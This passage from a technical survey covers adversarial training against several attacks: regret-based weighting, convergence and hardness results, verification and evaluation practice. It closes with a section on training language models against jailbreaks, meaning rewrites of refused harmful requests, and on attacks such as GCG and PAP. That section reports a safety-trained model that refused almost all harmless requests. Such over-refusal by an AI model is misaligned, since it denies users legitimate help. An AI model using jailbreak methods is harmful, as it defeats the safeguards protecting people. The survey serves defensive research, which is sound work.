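| Network E | 1 | 0 |
| Network F | 0.1 | 0.1 |

F achieves the single-network optimum, a loss of 0.1. If the two attacks have equal probabilities, the weighted loss is 0.5 for each of D and E and 0.1 for F, so the learner chooses F. Both attacks then cause the same loss, so their probabilities stay equal and the learner chooses F in every round.

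Now suppose the attacker draws one attack and the learner trains only against that one. The learner always answers with D or E and has zero loss. But any mixture of D and E has a loss of at least 0.5 under one of the attacks. The attacker's average regret is therefore at least 0.5 however long the run lasts, so the promised bound of 0.1 + ε is false.

Pokutta and Xu give a counterexample of this kind to a theorem on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal and colleagues (2015). The uncertain data are chosen by follow-the-perturbed-leader, and the decision maker responds to each draw. According to the theorem, the average decision should have a worst-case payoff of nearly 1. In the counterexample, its worst-case payoff is at most −0.2, even though another available decision guarantees 0.

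Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids the problem because its training oracle receives the whole distribution. The algorithm computes the probabilities without randomness, so the learner has nothing to anticipate. Drawing attacks at random within a round is also safe if the learner responds to many draws together. With 20 draws at even odds, F is the best response to the sample more than 99.9% of the time. Training a whole network against one draw is unsafe. Chen and colleagues' even-split baseline trained each network in a similar way and did much worse than networks trained on a mix.

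Pokutta and Xu also prove a bound for players who move simultaneously. The error is the sum of the two players' average regrets, so both need low regret. This version doesn't need a training oracle, but it requires a learner with low regret over all possible networks, which is no easier to obtain than the oracle.

### What convexity would supply

Some proofs for adversarial training use ordinary gradient steps and need no oracle. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) proves such a result for a method that takes one attack step per image, assuming that the loss is convex in the parameters and concave in the altered image. These assumptions fill the roles that the oracle, the attack search and the mixture play in Chen and colleagues' theorem.

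**Training.** If the loss is convex in θ, then for the best network θ*

loss(θ_t) − loss(θ*) ≤ ⟨∇loss(θ_t), θ_t − θ*⟩

The slope at the current network therefore limits how much lower any other network's loss can be, so a small gradient guarantees a small δ. For example, with a gradient of length 0.01 and a distance of 5 to θ*, the loss is at most 0.05 above the minimum.

**Attack search.** When the loss is concave in the altered image, this inequality holds in the opposite direction. The attacker's average shortfall then shrinks even with one gradient step per round, so γ needs no separate assumption.

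**Output.** Convexity in θ also allows the designer to deploy one network with averaged parameters instead of the mixture.

Under these assumptions, the averaged network's worst-case loss approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T. Huang and colleagues experiment with deep residual networks, which satisfy neither assumption, and acknowledge that the loss is not concave in the input.

### Training error: what gradient descent achieves

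Without convexity, a small gradient gives no bound on δ. For example, the network f(x) = abx has two parameters, a and b, each between 0 and 1. If it is trained to output 1 when x = 1, the loss is (1 − ab)². At a = b = 0 both partial derivatives are zero, so gradient descent stays there with a loss of 1, although a = b = 1 gives a loss of 0. A random starting point would avoid this trap, but δ can still be as large as possible when the gradient is zero.

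Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, developed a form of regret that gradient methods can keep low when losses are non-convex. They note that keeping ordinary regret low is NP-hard in general for such losses, because a learner facing the same loss in every round would have to find its global minimum.

Let f_t(θ) = Σ_i q_t(i) L_i(θ) be the weighted loss in round t, and let F_t be the average of the last w of these functions. The local regret is

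Σ_t ‖∇F_t(θ_t)‖²

If the parameters have limits, local regret includes only the part of the gradient that a step can follow without leaving the permitted set. Low local regret means that, in most rounds, the loss averaged over recent rounds is nearly flat at the network's current parameters.

The averaging is necessary. Suppose the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, and a coin toss in each round decides whether the loss is θ or −θ. The learner chooses θ before the toss, so in at least half of the rounds, on average, it could have lowered the loss by moving θ within that range. Hazan and colleagues use such losses to show that any algorithm can be forced to have local regret of order T/w².

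Their algorithm matches this rate for bounded, smooth losses. After each round, it takes gradient steps on F_t until the gradient falls below a tolerance proportional to 1/w. Doubling w cuts the bound on the average squared gradient to a quarter but requires four times as many gradient computations. *Regret minimization in stochastic non-convex learning via a proximal-gradient approach* (2020) extends the idea to noisy gradients, such as those from training on batches.

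However, local regret cannot replace δ in the error budget, because a learner that stays at a = b = 0 in the example has no local regret. The equilibrium that corresponds to low local regret is also weaker than the usual one, since it requires only that each player's recent average loss be nearly flat. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) calls it non-standard because its stability is not defined in terms of a distribution over the players' strategies.

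### The hardness of min-max optimisation

If both players follow gradients, even a local solution can be hard to find. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a simple game with no stable outcome. One player chooses x to minimise (x − y)² and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. No pair is stable because the first player gains by matching y whenever the numbers differ, and the second gains by moving away once they are equal. For general functions, deciding whether a stable pair exists is NP-hard, even if a fixed amount of error is acceptable.

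Daskalakis and colleagues therefore study local solutions, where neither player can gain more than a small amount by a short move. Such a solution always exists if the moves are short enough relative to the smoothness of the function, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm, and its best-known member is computing a Nash equilibrium.

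They also prove a lower bound that does not rely on any such conjecture. An algorithm that can query only the function's values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, the steepness, the smoothness constant and the inverse of the error. By contrast, finding an approximate local minimum of a single function takes a number of queries proportional to the inverse of the error.

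The 2020 proof does not cover adversarial training, because it lets one player's choice limit the other's. In adversarial training, the limit on an altered image does not depend on the network's parameters. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closed this gap by proving PPAD-hardness for players who choose freely from separate cubes. The paper connects this result to the cycling that practitioners see. In gradient descent on one function, the function's value measures progress because it falls with each sufficiently small step, but gradient descent-ascent, in which one player descends and the other ascends, has no such built-in measure.

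These results apply to the game between parameters and pixels. The game between parameters and attack weights is easier in one respect, because the weighted loss is linear in the weights. Bernasconi and Castiglioni note that many algorithms converge at polynomial rates when the function is concave in the maximising player's choice, which includes the linear case. But when the loss is not convex in θ, convergence usually means reaching a nearly flat point, which leaves δ unknown. The hardness proofs also use specially constructed functions, so common networks and datasets could still be much easier.

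### Convergence results for wide and shallow networks

A few proofs show that adversarial training reaches a good network under restrictive conditions. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) describes two earlier ones. Gao and colleagues (2019) proved that training reaches a low loss under the training attack if the activation functions are smooth and the width is exponential in the input dimension. A different Zhang and colleagues (2020) reduced the required width to a polynomial and covered ReLU networks. Both proofs start the parameters from a specific random distribution and require a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model during training. They also assume that the attack search succeeds.

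Mianjy and Arora's own theorem holds for networks of any width and includes the search for attacks. It covers two-layer leaky ReLU networks in which only the first layer is trained, and attacks limited in l2 norm. The data must have two classes that a linear classifier can separate by a margin larger than the attack limit. A robust linear classifier therefore exists and τ is zero, so the theorem does not cover conflicts between attacks.

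They also change the loss that the attacker maximises from the usual cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−z)), to −log(1 + e^z). Here z is the network's score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so it is negative when the network is wrong. Both losses rise as z falls, so the most damaging image is the same. But the new loss is steepest when the network is confidently correct, which helps PGD make progress. In their experiments, the change did not significantly affect the trained networks' performance.

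The guarantee counts only attacks that fool the network by a certain margin, except for linear networks, where it counts all of them. Even a linear network may need up to 90 million training examples to reach an expected error of 5%, given inputs of length at most 1, a margin of 0.1 and an attack limit of 0.05.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that alternating gradient steps converge to an approximate equilibrium when both players are two-layer networks with smooth activations. The game must be convex-concave in the networks' outputs, although it is not in their parameters. Specifically, each player has a strongly convex loss on its own outputs, and a bilinear term connects the two players.

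| Result | Network | Required width | What training reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Smooth activations | Exponential in the input dimension | Low training loss under the training attack |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | ReLU | Polynomial | Low training loss under the training attack |
| Mianjy and Arora | Two layers, leaky ReLU | Any | Low error on new data from linearly separable classes |
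| Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | Two layers per player, smooth activations | About n³/d | Approximate equilibrium of a hidden convex-concave game |

In the last row, n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, n³/d is about 40 billion hidden units, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Standard adversarial training also lacks the required form, because the altered image is fed into the classifier rather than combined with its output in a bilinear term. None of the four results bounds δ for the networks that people train against several attacks in practice.

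### Search error: lower and upper bounds on the loss

A stronger attack search can give only a lower bound on γ. Huang and colleagues tested a large CIFAR-10 network trained with ten-step PGD. Its accuracy was 55.5% under ten-step PGD and 51.3% under AutoAttack, so ten-step PGD understated the error by at least 4.2 points. The difference was between 4.4 and 6.1 points for the faster training methods they tested, excluding one whose network lost all robustness.

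That network shows how large γ can become. It was trained on a single attack step from a random starting point and classified 80.2% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.01% under ten-step PGD. In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under the single-step attack suddenly rises during training while accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero.

If the attacker measured losses with the same single step, multiplicative weights would move training away from an attack that nearly always succeeds. Measuring the losses for the weight updates with a stronger search would expose the failure, and would take only modest extra computation if the updates use a small validation set.

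Huang and colleagues prevent the collapse by taking smaller attack steps on images where the loss has a large gradient. Their network reached 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack after 1.6 hours of training, compared with 51.3% after 8.5 hours for ten-step PGD. The method makes low-compute search more reliable but does not bound γ.

#### Verified upper bounds

An upper limit on γ requires a proof that no permitted change causes a higher loss. One method tracks the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Let a network with one input have the score

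f(x) = 0.5 + max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

where a positive score is correct and the attacker may choose any x from −1 to 1. The true score is always between 0.5 and 1.5, so no attack succeeds. But tracking the ranges separately gives 0 to 2 for the first unit and 0 to 1 for the second, and hence −0.5 to 2.5 for the score. This method cannot rule out a mistake, because it ignores that both units depend on the same x.

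Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves it. For negative x, the second unit is zero and the score is at least 0.5. For positive x, the first unit is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5. But each unit whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so exact verification can take exponential time, and 30 such units can produce about a billion cases. Range tracking takes about twice the computation of a normal prediction, but its bounds can be very loose in deep networks.

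γ is at most the difference between a verified upper bound on the loss and the loss that the search found. The designer can also use verified upper bounds throughout the algorithm, both for training and for the weights. This removes γ from the error budget, but τ becomes the smallest worst-case verified loss that any network attains. The new τ can be much higher than the original, because the network must be easy to verify as well as robust.

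A loss close to the maximum is easier to find when the attack has few parameters. If the loss changes by at most G per degree of rotation, testing every whole degree from −30 to 30 takes 61 tests and finds a loss within G/2 of the maximum. Adding whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction raises the number of tests to 2,989. An attack on 3,072 separate pixel values would need far too many tests for this method. A fixed corruption needs no search, so γ is zero.

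### From training images to new images

Upper bounds on g exist, but they are uninformative for large networks. With k = 10 possible alterations per input, a VC dimension of one million and a permitted gap of 0.05, the bound of Attias and colleagues requires about nine billion training inputs, ignoring constant factors. If pixels can change continuously, k is infinite, which makes the bound infinite too.

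The bound's factor of k ln k comes from the union loss, which takes the largest of k losses on each input. This maximum can vary in more ways than any single loss. The worst-attack loss over K fixed corruptions averages each corruption's loss over inputs before taking the maximum. A standard bound can then handle each corruption separately, and K adds only a term of order ln K to the data requirement. If each attack searches for its own worst image, the standard bound no longer applies to the individual attacks, and only the extra data needed to combine them stays logarithmic in K.

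In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that learning is possible even with infinitely many alterations, provided that the learner may return a predictor from outside the original class. For some classes with a VC dimension of one, no method that must return a member of the class can learn to be robust, even if a perfectly robust member exists. A majority vote over several members can lie outside the class, so it may succeed. This is another reason to deploy an ensemble, although the theorem does not show that any particular class of neural networks is one of these classes.

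#### When the permitted changes are unknown

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study a learner that has no description of the permitted changes and must rely on an attack procedure. A perfect procedure takes a predictor and a labelled example, and either returns a permitted altered version that fools the predictor or confirms that none exists. Calling the perfect procedures for several attacks in turn gives a perfect procedure for the union of their permitted changes.

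Their simplest algorithm resembles adversarial training:

1. Go through the training examples and run the attack procedure on each.
2. If it finds a mistake, give the altered example to an online learner, which updates the predictor.
3. Repeat until the procedure finds no mistake on any training example.

If some predictor in the class stays correct under every permitted change, this algorithm needs on the order of Lit/ε training examples to reach an error of ε on new data. Lit is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes the best online learner makes in the worst case. For Lit = 1,000 and an error of 5%, the algorithm needs roughly 20,000 examples and up to 20 million calls to the attack procedure, ignoring constants. The Littlestone dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension, even for linear classifiers. Montasser and colleagues give a second algorithm that needs a number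 of examples independent of the Littlestone dimension, but its number of attack calls can be exponential in the VC dimension.

They also note that no such guarantee was known for ordinary adversarial training, not even against future PGD attacks. Mianjy and Arora later proved one for shallow networks with linearly separable data.

For imperfect attackers such as PGD, Montasser and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that error on new inputs is low against the same attacker, provided the attacker does not learn or adapt. The error can be much higher against a different attacker that is better at finding damaging changes.

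## Judging whether mixing attacks made the network more robust

The error budget contains terms that nobody can compute for a deep network, so a designer has to test experimentally whether mixing attacks helped. The outcome depends on the attack limits, the strength of the search and the comparison methods, so the designer should settle these before looking at any results.

### The procedure

1. Write down the attacks, their limits and the objective, which may be average, worst-attack or union accuracy.
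2. Set aside some attacks that no method may use for training or tuning.
3. Train one network with the adaptive mix. Train others by sampling attacks uniformly, by always using the attack with the highest loss, and by using each attack alone. Give every method the same architecture, data, computation and parameter averaging.
4. Choose the checkpoint for each run on validation images, using only the training attacks.
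5. Attack the test images with a stronger search than training used, and include an attack that needs no gradients. Record which attacks fool the network on which images.
6. Report accuracy on unaltered images, under each attack, under the worst single attack and under the union. List the held-out attacks separately.
7. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds.

Union accuracy requires the image-by-image record, since separate accuracies of 60% and 55% are compatible with a union accuracy anywhere from 15% to 55%.

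A comparison at equal computation has to count the searches that set the attack weights, so uniform sampling, which doesn't need them, should get correspondingly more training. The methods should also use the same averaging, because averaging may explain part of the lead of multiplicative weights in the six-attack experiments of Awasthi and colleagues.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much accuracy varies between runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so a two-point lead is just over two standard errors. With a standard deviation of six points, about what Awasthi and colleagues saw without averaging, each method would need 72 runs for a two-point lead to equal two standard errors.

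### Fixing the limits and strengthening the search

Changing the attack limit can change how defences rank. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at different l2 limits, and 17 moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places as the l-infinity limit varied.

They recommend plotting accuracy against the limit on the size of the attack's change. This takes only one search per image if the attack looks for the smallest change that fools the network. Accuracy at limit r is the share of images for which the smallest such change found is larger than r. More searching can find smaller changes and lower the curve, but it can't raise it. A designer can therefore reject a new network early if its curve after a short search lies below an older network's curve after a full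 search.

To make the search stronger, Scionis and colleagues divide a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes through the network) among several attacks. Their algorithm starts with no queries for any attack. At each step it gives one attack more queries, choosing the increase that improves the results most per added query. Results improve as the combined attacks come closer to the best result that any attack in the pool finds for each image. The algorithm has no regret guarantee, but this is not a problem because the networks under test do not change in response to the attacks.

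The allowances were chosen on 17 networks and tested on 13 others, with 12,000 queries per image. At the standard limits, accuracy under the new pool of attacks averaged 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack for l2 and 0.6 points lower for l1, but 0.2 points higher for l-infinity. Neither search is always stronger, so a careful evaluation should run both and count the network as fooled on an image if either succeeds. AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses no gradients, whereas every attack in the new pool relies on them, so the pool may miss gradient masking.

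The same measurements show why the comparison should include single-attack training. A CIFAR-10 network from Maini and colleagues, trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together, had accuracies of 41.3%, 58.9% and 35.5% against the three under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 that another group trained only on l2 did better on all three, with 43.1%, 77.1% and 44.1%. The two networks differ in more than their training attacks, so the result shows that a better training recipe can outweigh the benefit of mixing, not that mixing is harmful. Only a single-attack baseline trained with the same recipe can separate the effect of mixing from that of the recipe.

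### Choosing the objective before seeing the results

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of training a CIFAR-10 network against four attacks: l2 noise, l-infinity noise, StAdv (which slightly bends the image) and ReColor (which shifts its colours).

| Method | Average accuracy | Union accuracy | Training hours |
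|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| AVG | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| Uniform sampling | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| Continual training with a penalty | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

Continual training, which adds the attacks one at a time, has the best average accuracy by more than four points, but MAX has the best union accuracy by 2.5 points. Someone who chose the objective after seeing the results could call either method the best. Uniform sampling matches AVG in about a quarter of the time, so beating only AVG is weak evidence in favor of a compute-heavy adaptive method.

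### Warning signs during training

Logging attack weights and losses can reveal problems long before the final test. Most of the diagnoses here are inferences from the update rule, not experimental findings.

If the mixture puts all the weight on one attack, this may be correct, since one attack can be harder than the others for every network. It can also mean that the attack's limit is too high or that the search for the other attacks is failing. Comparing the network with a specialist trained only on the dominant attack helps to distinguish these cases. If the specialist's error is 60% and the mixed network's is 62%, further training on that attack can gain little. The designer may then prefer to subtract each specialist's error from the mixed network's error on the same attack before updating the weights.

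**Oscillating weights.** Some oscillation in the attack weights is normal, as in the five-round game, and it is harmless if the designer deploys the mixture. In a single network that keeps training, it may mean that training on each attack undoes the robustness gained from the previous one. In that case, the losses should rise and fall with the weights. If the losses stay level while the weights jump, the measurements are probably noisy or the step size η is too large. More validation images help with the noise, and a smaller η helps with both problems.

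Low loss in training but high loss under a stronger search suggests gradient masking. A simple check is to raise the l-infinity limit to 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1. The attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. Any higher accuracy means the search has failed.

Two attacks can also give conflicting measures of robustness because they maximise different losses. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network on l2 PGD and tracked its accuracy under l2 PGD and the l2 Carlini–Wagner attack. At times its accuracy rose under PGD and fell under Carlini–Wagner.

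If average accuracy across the attacks rises while accuracy against the worst one falls, the network is getting better against easy attacks by getting worse against a hard one. This is acceptable if the goal was to raise the average. Under multiplicative weights the decline should not last, because the hard attack keeps gaining weight. A long decline therefore suggests that the payoffs don't measure what the designer cares about.

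Attack weights based on cross-entropy depend on the scale of the loss, so an attack that causes few errors can get the most weight. Recomputing the weights from the logged error rates shows how much the choice of loss affects them.

#### An invented log

The numbers below are invented. A designer trains one network on three attacks: pixel noise under an l-infinity limit, l1 noise, and rotation. The designer updates the weights with cross-entropy and η = 1. Each cell lists the numbers for the three attacks in that order.

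| Round | Probabilities | Cross-entropy, training search | Error, training search | Error, stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.6, 1.5, 2.4 | 50%, 48%, 30% | 53%, 55%, 31% |
| 2 | 0.24, 0.22, 0.54 | 1.6, 1.1, 2.2 | 50%, 36%, 28% | 54%, 57%, 29% |
| 3 | 0.18, 0.10, 0.72 | 1.7, 0.7, 2.1 | 53%, 24%, 26% | 57%, 62%, 27% |
| 4 | 0.14, 0.03, 0.83 | 1.8, 0.5, 2.0 | 56%, 17%, 25% | 60%, 68%, 26% |

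The average error fell from 43% to 33% when measured with the search used in training, but rose from 46% to 51% when measured with the stronger search. The worst-attack error also rose under the stronger search, from 55% to 68%.

Two separate faults explain this. The scale of the loss determines the weights, so rotation gets most of the training even though pixel noise causes about twice as many errors. In round 4, rotation's cross-entropy of 2.0 comes from errors on a quarter of the images. That is an average of up to 8 per mistake, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0003 for the correct label.

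The second fault concerns l1 noise. Its measured error drops from 48% to 17% even though the network trains on it less and less, which is suspicious in itself. The stronger search finds an error of 68%, so the network has probably learned to make the l1 search fail. Because the measured loss is low, the network then loses most of the l1 training that might have corrected the problem.

The designer can fix this by updating the weights with error rates from the stronger search, measured on a few hundred validation images. Applied to these four rounds with η = 1, that rule would give probabilities of 40%, 47% and 13% for the next round, instead of 12%, 1% and 88%. In a real run the networks would also have changed, so we cannot tell from the log how much accuracy this would gain. The designer should also replace the l1 search used in training, since more training with a search that fails would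 improve the network little.

### Where multi-attack robustness stands

In 2023, Dai and colleagues published MultiRobustBench, a benchmark for testing defences against multiple attacks. A later paper by Dai and colleagues cites it for the finding that defences designed for unforeseen attacks do not achieve high robustness across attacks. The better-known RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks separately for l2 and l-infinity attacks, so a high rank on it is weak evidence of high union accuracy.

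A more recent set of union results comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*. Their network is a mixture of experts, which contains several versions of some layers and a router that picks one version for each input. The method has four stages:

1. Train one network θ_1 on l1 attacks and another, θ_2, on l-infinity attacks.
2. Connect them by a curve of networks, φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_1 + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ_2. Keep the end points fixed and train ω with MSD at random positions t between 0 and 1.
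3. Among the networks on the curve whose worst-attack accuracy is within two points of the best, pick those that do best on unaltered images and on each of the three attacks. Copy their most attack-sensitive layers into the experts, and share the remaining layers.
4. Fine-tune the experts and the router on a mix of unaltered images and MSD attacks.

The table compares the result with MSD and with ERMC, an earlier method that deploys a single network from such a curve. The CIFAR-100 experiments use the usual CIFAR limits. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the limits are 75 for l1, 2 for l2 and 4/255 for l-infinity.

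| Dataset and method | Unaltered | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: MSD | 54.7% | 24.9% | 33.2% | 17.6% | 15.2% ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100: ERMC | 55.7% | 17.4% | 35.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100: Robust CurveMoE | 58.3% | 28.4% | 36.5% | 19.7% | 18.2% ± 0.7 |
| ImageNet-100: MSD | 69.9% | 62.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% | 35.8% ± 0.3 |
| ImageNet-100: ERMC | 67.2% | 42.2% | 50.7% | 40.5% | 37.5% ± 1.0 |
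| ImageNet-100: Robust CurveMoE | 73.6% | 67.6% | 54.3% | 42.0% | 39.7% ± 0.5 |

The new network leads the better baseline by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet-100. But it has more parameters than a single MSD network, and its CIFAR-100 version takes 300 epochs to train the two end points and another 100 for the curve and fine-tuning. Its lead may come partly from this extra size and training time. Even with these advantages, the best network resists all three attacks on fewer than one in five CIFAR-100 images.

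The true union accuracy may be lower still. Zhang and Wang also tested an l-infinity attack that steers the router towards the l1 expert and tries to fool that expert. This attack reduced accuracy to 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, both below the reported union accuracy. If these figures describe the whole network at the usual l-infinity limits, they are upper bounds on its union accuracy.

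Higher accuracy under ordinary attacks can also be misleading. Zhang and Wang tried allowing experts whose worst-attack accuracy was within ten points of the best, rather than two. On ImageNet-100, this raised accuracy under ordinary l-infinity attacks from 42.0% to 47.5%, but accuracy under the attack on the router fell from 38.2% to 15.7%. A network that chooses between experts therefore needs to be tested against attacks that target that choice.

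*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) treats the network's parameters as random variables and adds a loss term that penalizes correlations between them, estimated from the network's activations. A bound on the gap between robust error on training images and on new ones, for changes limited in l2 norm, motivates the penalty. *S2O* does not change the attacks, so a designer can combine its penalty with RAMP and still let RAMP choose attacks as before.

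Robust CurveMoE relies on MSD and S2O has no rule for choosing attacks, so neither uses regret-based weights. Calibrated Adversarial Sampling adapts its sampling but has no published union accuracies. These results therefore show how hard the problem remains, but they are not evidence for or against multiplicative weights.

### Held-out attacks

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether making a network equally robust to its training attacks also helps against others. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), adds the variance of the attack losses to their average:

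(1/K) Σ_i L_i(θ) + β · Var(L_1(θ), …, L_K(θ))

Two attacks with losses of 0.4 and 0.8 have the same average as two with losses of 0.6, but only the first pair incurs a penalty. Differentiating the expression shows how REx divides up the training. With L̄ for the average loss, the gradient is

(1/K) Σ_i [1 + 2β(L_i − L̄)] ∇L_i

REx is thus another way of weighting attacks by their losses. Like E-AT's sampling rule, it has no regret guarantee. An attack's weight becomes negative once its loss is more than 1/(2β) below the average, and training then makes the network worse against that attack. This is consistent with the experiments, in which REx often reduced accuracy on the easiest attacks and on unaltered images.

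The held-out attacks included stronger settings of familiar attacks as well as AutoAttack, which no network had trained on. Against ensembles of attacks, REx reached 25.9% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 3.4% for the best earlier method, and 23.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.9%.

Tests on a wider range of held-out attacks give worse results, and show that robustness to a few attacks does not extend to all others. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on l2 attacks alone and tested it on 12 attacks, including snow, wood grain and kaleidoscope patterns. Average accuracy was 44.3%, but union accuracy was 0.1%. Their best penalty raised union accuracy to 6.2%, or to 8.4% for a network trained on l-infinity attacks.

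### Attacks discovered after deployment

When a new attack appears, the designer can fine-tune the existing network instead of starting again. Dai and colleagues began with l2 attacks and then introduced StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor in turn, with ten epochs of fine-tuning for each. Fine-tuning only on StAdv reduced accuracy against l2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. Fine-tuning next on only l-infinity attacks reduced accuracy against StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%.

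Their remedy penalises the largest distance an attack can move the network's output scores from their values on the unaltered image. If the loss changes by at most M times the distance moved, the loss under each attack differs from the loss on unaltered images by at most M times the average distance that attack moves the scores. The gap between the losses under two attacks is therefore at most M times the sum of their average distances, plus a sampling error. Training directly reduces the distance only for the attack it uses, so the bound doesn't guarantee a small gap for a new attack that moves the scores much further.

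The penalty helped considerably in practice. With it, fine-tuning on StAdv reduced l2 accuracy only from 69.8% to 62.2%. Before StAdv was added to training, the penalty had already raised accuracy against it from 2.1% to 48.2%, though it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.7 points and roughly doubled the initial training time. The final network combined the penalty with E-AT's sampling rule. On CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all four attacks still worked better.

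Multiplicative weights needs an adjustment when attacks are added during a run. Suppose three attacks have each had an average loss of 0.5 over 40 rounds with η = 0.5. Each then has a weight of e^10, or about 22,000. A new attack with the usual starting weight of 1 would have a probability of about 0.0015%, so the network would hardly ever train on it. Resetting all the weights to 1 avoids this, and the regret bound then applies from the restart.

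### A range of attack strengths

A later attacker may also use a familiar attack with a different limit. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, train a single network that takes the attack limit as an extra input and uses it to rescale its internal features. During training they draw l-infinity limits at random from a fixed distribution, without regret-based weights.

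The table shows accuracy for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD. The last column is the average over limits of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in units of 1/255.

| Network | Unaltered | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained at 8/255 | 84.1% | 65.7% | 43.1% | 69.8% |
| Ordinary, trained on random limits | 87.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% | 71.2% |
| Conditional, given the true limit | 93.9% | 66.4% | 45.2% | 74.7% |
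| Conditional, always given 8/255 | 87.4% | 69.8% | 45.2% | 73.1% |

An attacker does not normally reveal the limit, so the last row is the fair comparison. The average in that row is 1.9 points higher than for ordinary training on random limits. The network also generalises to limits it was not trained on, with 57.6% accuracy at 6/255 compared with 54.5% for the best ordinarily trained network. But its accuracy falls to 11.7% if it is given a limit of zero and the attacker uses 8/255.

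The benefit also depends on the dataset. With a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the conditional network reached 21.8% accuracy at 8/255 even when given the true limit, compared with 39.6% for an ordinary network trained at that limit. A larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does, so an opponent who can choose any limit up to 8/255 can always use the largest. Against that opponent, accuracy at 8/255 matters more than the average over limits, which can hide a large loss.

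## Training language models against a changing mix of attacks

An attacker tries to get a language model to produce harmful output that it was trained to withhold, such as instructions for a crime. The attacker starts with a request the model refuses and rewrites it until the model answers. Researchers call a successful rewrite a jailbreak. Training against jailbreaks has the same structure as adversarial training on images.

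### What changes when the input is text

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The attacker cannot change a token by 8/255, so PGD cannot take small steps. Text also has no natural equivalent of the distance limit r. A rewrite may share no words with the original request and still mean the same thing, so the permitted set S(x) contains every prompt that keeps the meaning, a set that nobody can list in full.

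Measuring the loss is also harder. A classifier's output can be checked against the correct label, but harmful answers take too many forms for such a simple check. Most training methods therefore use a second language model as a judge. If the judge makes mistakes, the payoffs are wrong, and training may reinforce outputs that exploit those mistakes.

The defender can also win simply by refusing every request, since it then never produces harmful output. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested a Llama 3.1 8B model trained against perturbations of its internal activations. It produced almost no harmful answers, but its compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

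The payoff therefore has to include helpfulness. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, give the defender 1 point for a harmless response and −1 for a harmful one. They add 0.5 if the defender was right to answer or refuse, and subtract 0.5 if it was wrong. The totals are:

| | Refuses | Answers harmlessly | Answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign request | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

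Half of the training requests are benign, so refusing everything earns 1.0 on average, while refusing only the harmful requests and answering the rest harmlessly earns 1.5. The defender often cannot be sure which type a request is. Suppose a request is harmful with probability p, and answering a harmful request always produces harmful output. Refusing then earns 0.5 + p on average and answering earns 1.5 − 3p, so answering is better only if p is below 25%. This threshold, and therefore how cautious the model should be, depends on the rewards the designer chooses.

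### A fixed mix of attacks

Training a language model on one text attack protects it poorly against others, as with image attacks. *MixAT* (2025) compares versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on two attacks. GCG searches for damaging sequences of tokens, while PAP rewords the whole request. The model trained on GCG never failed under GCG but failed on 65% of requests under PAP. The model trained on PAP failed on 2.5% of requests under PAP and 55% under GCG.

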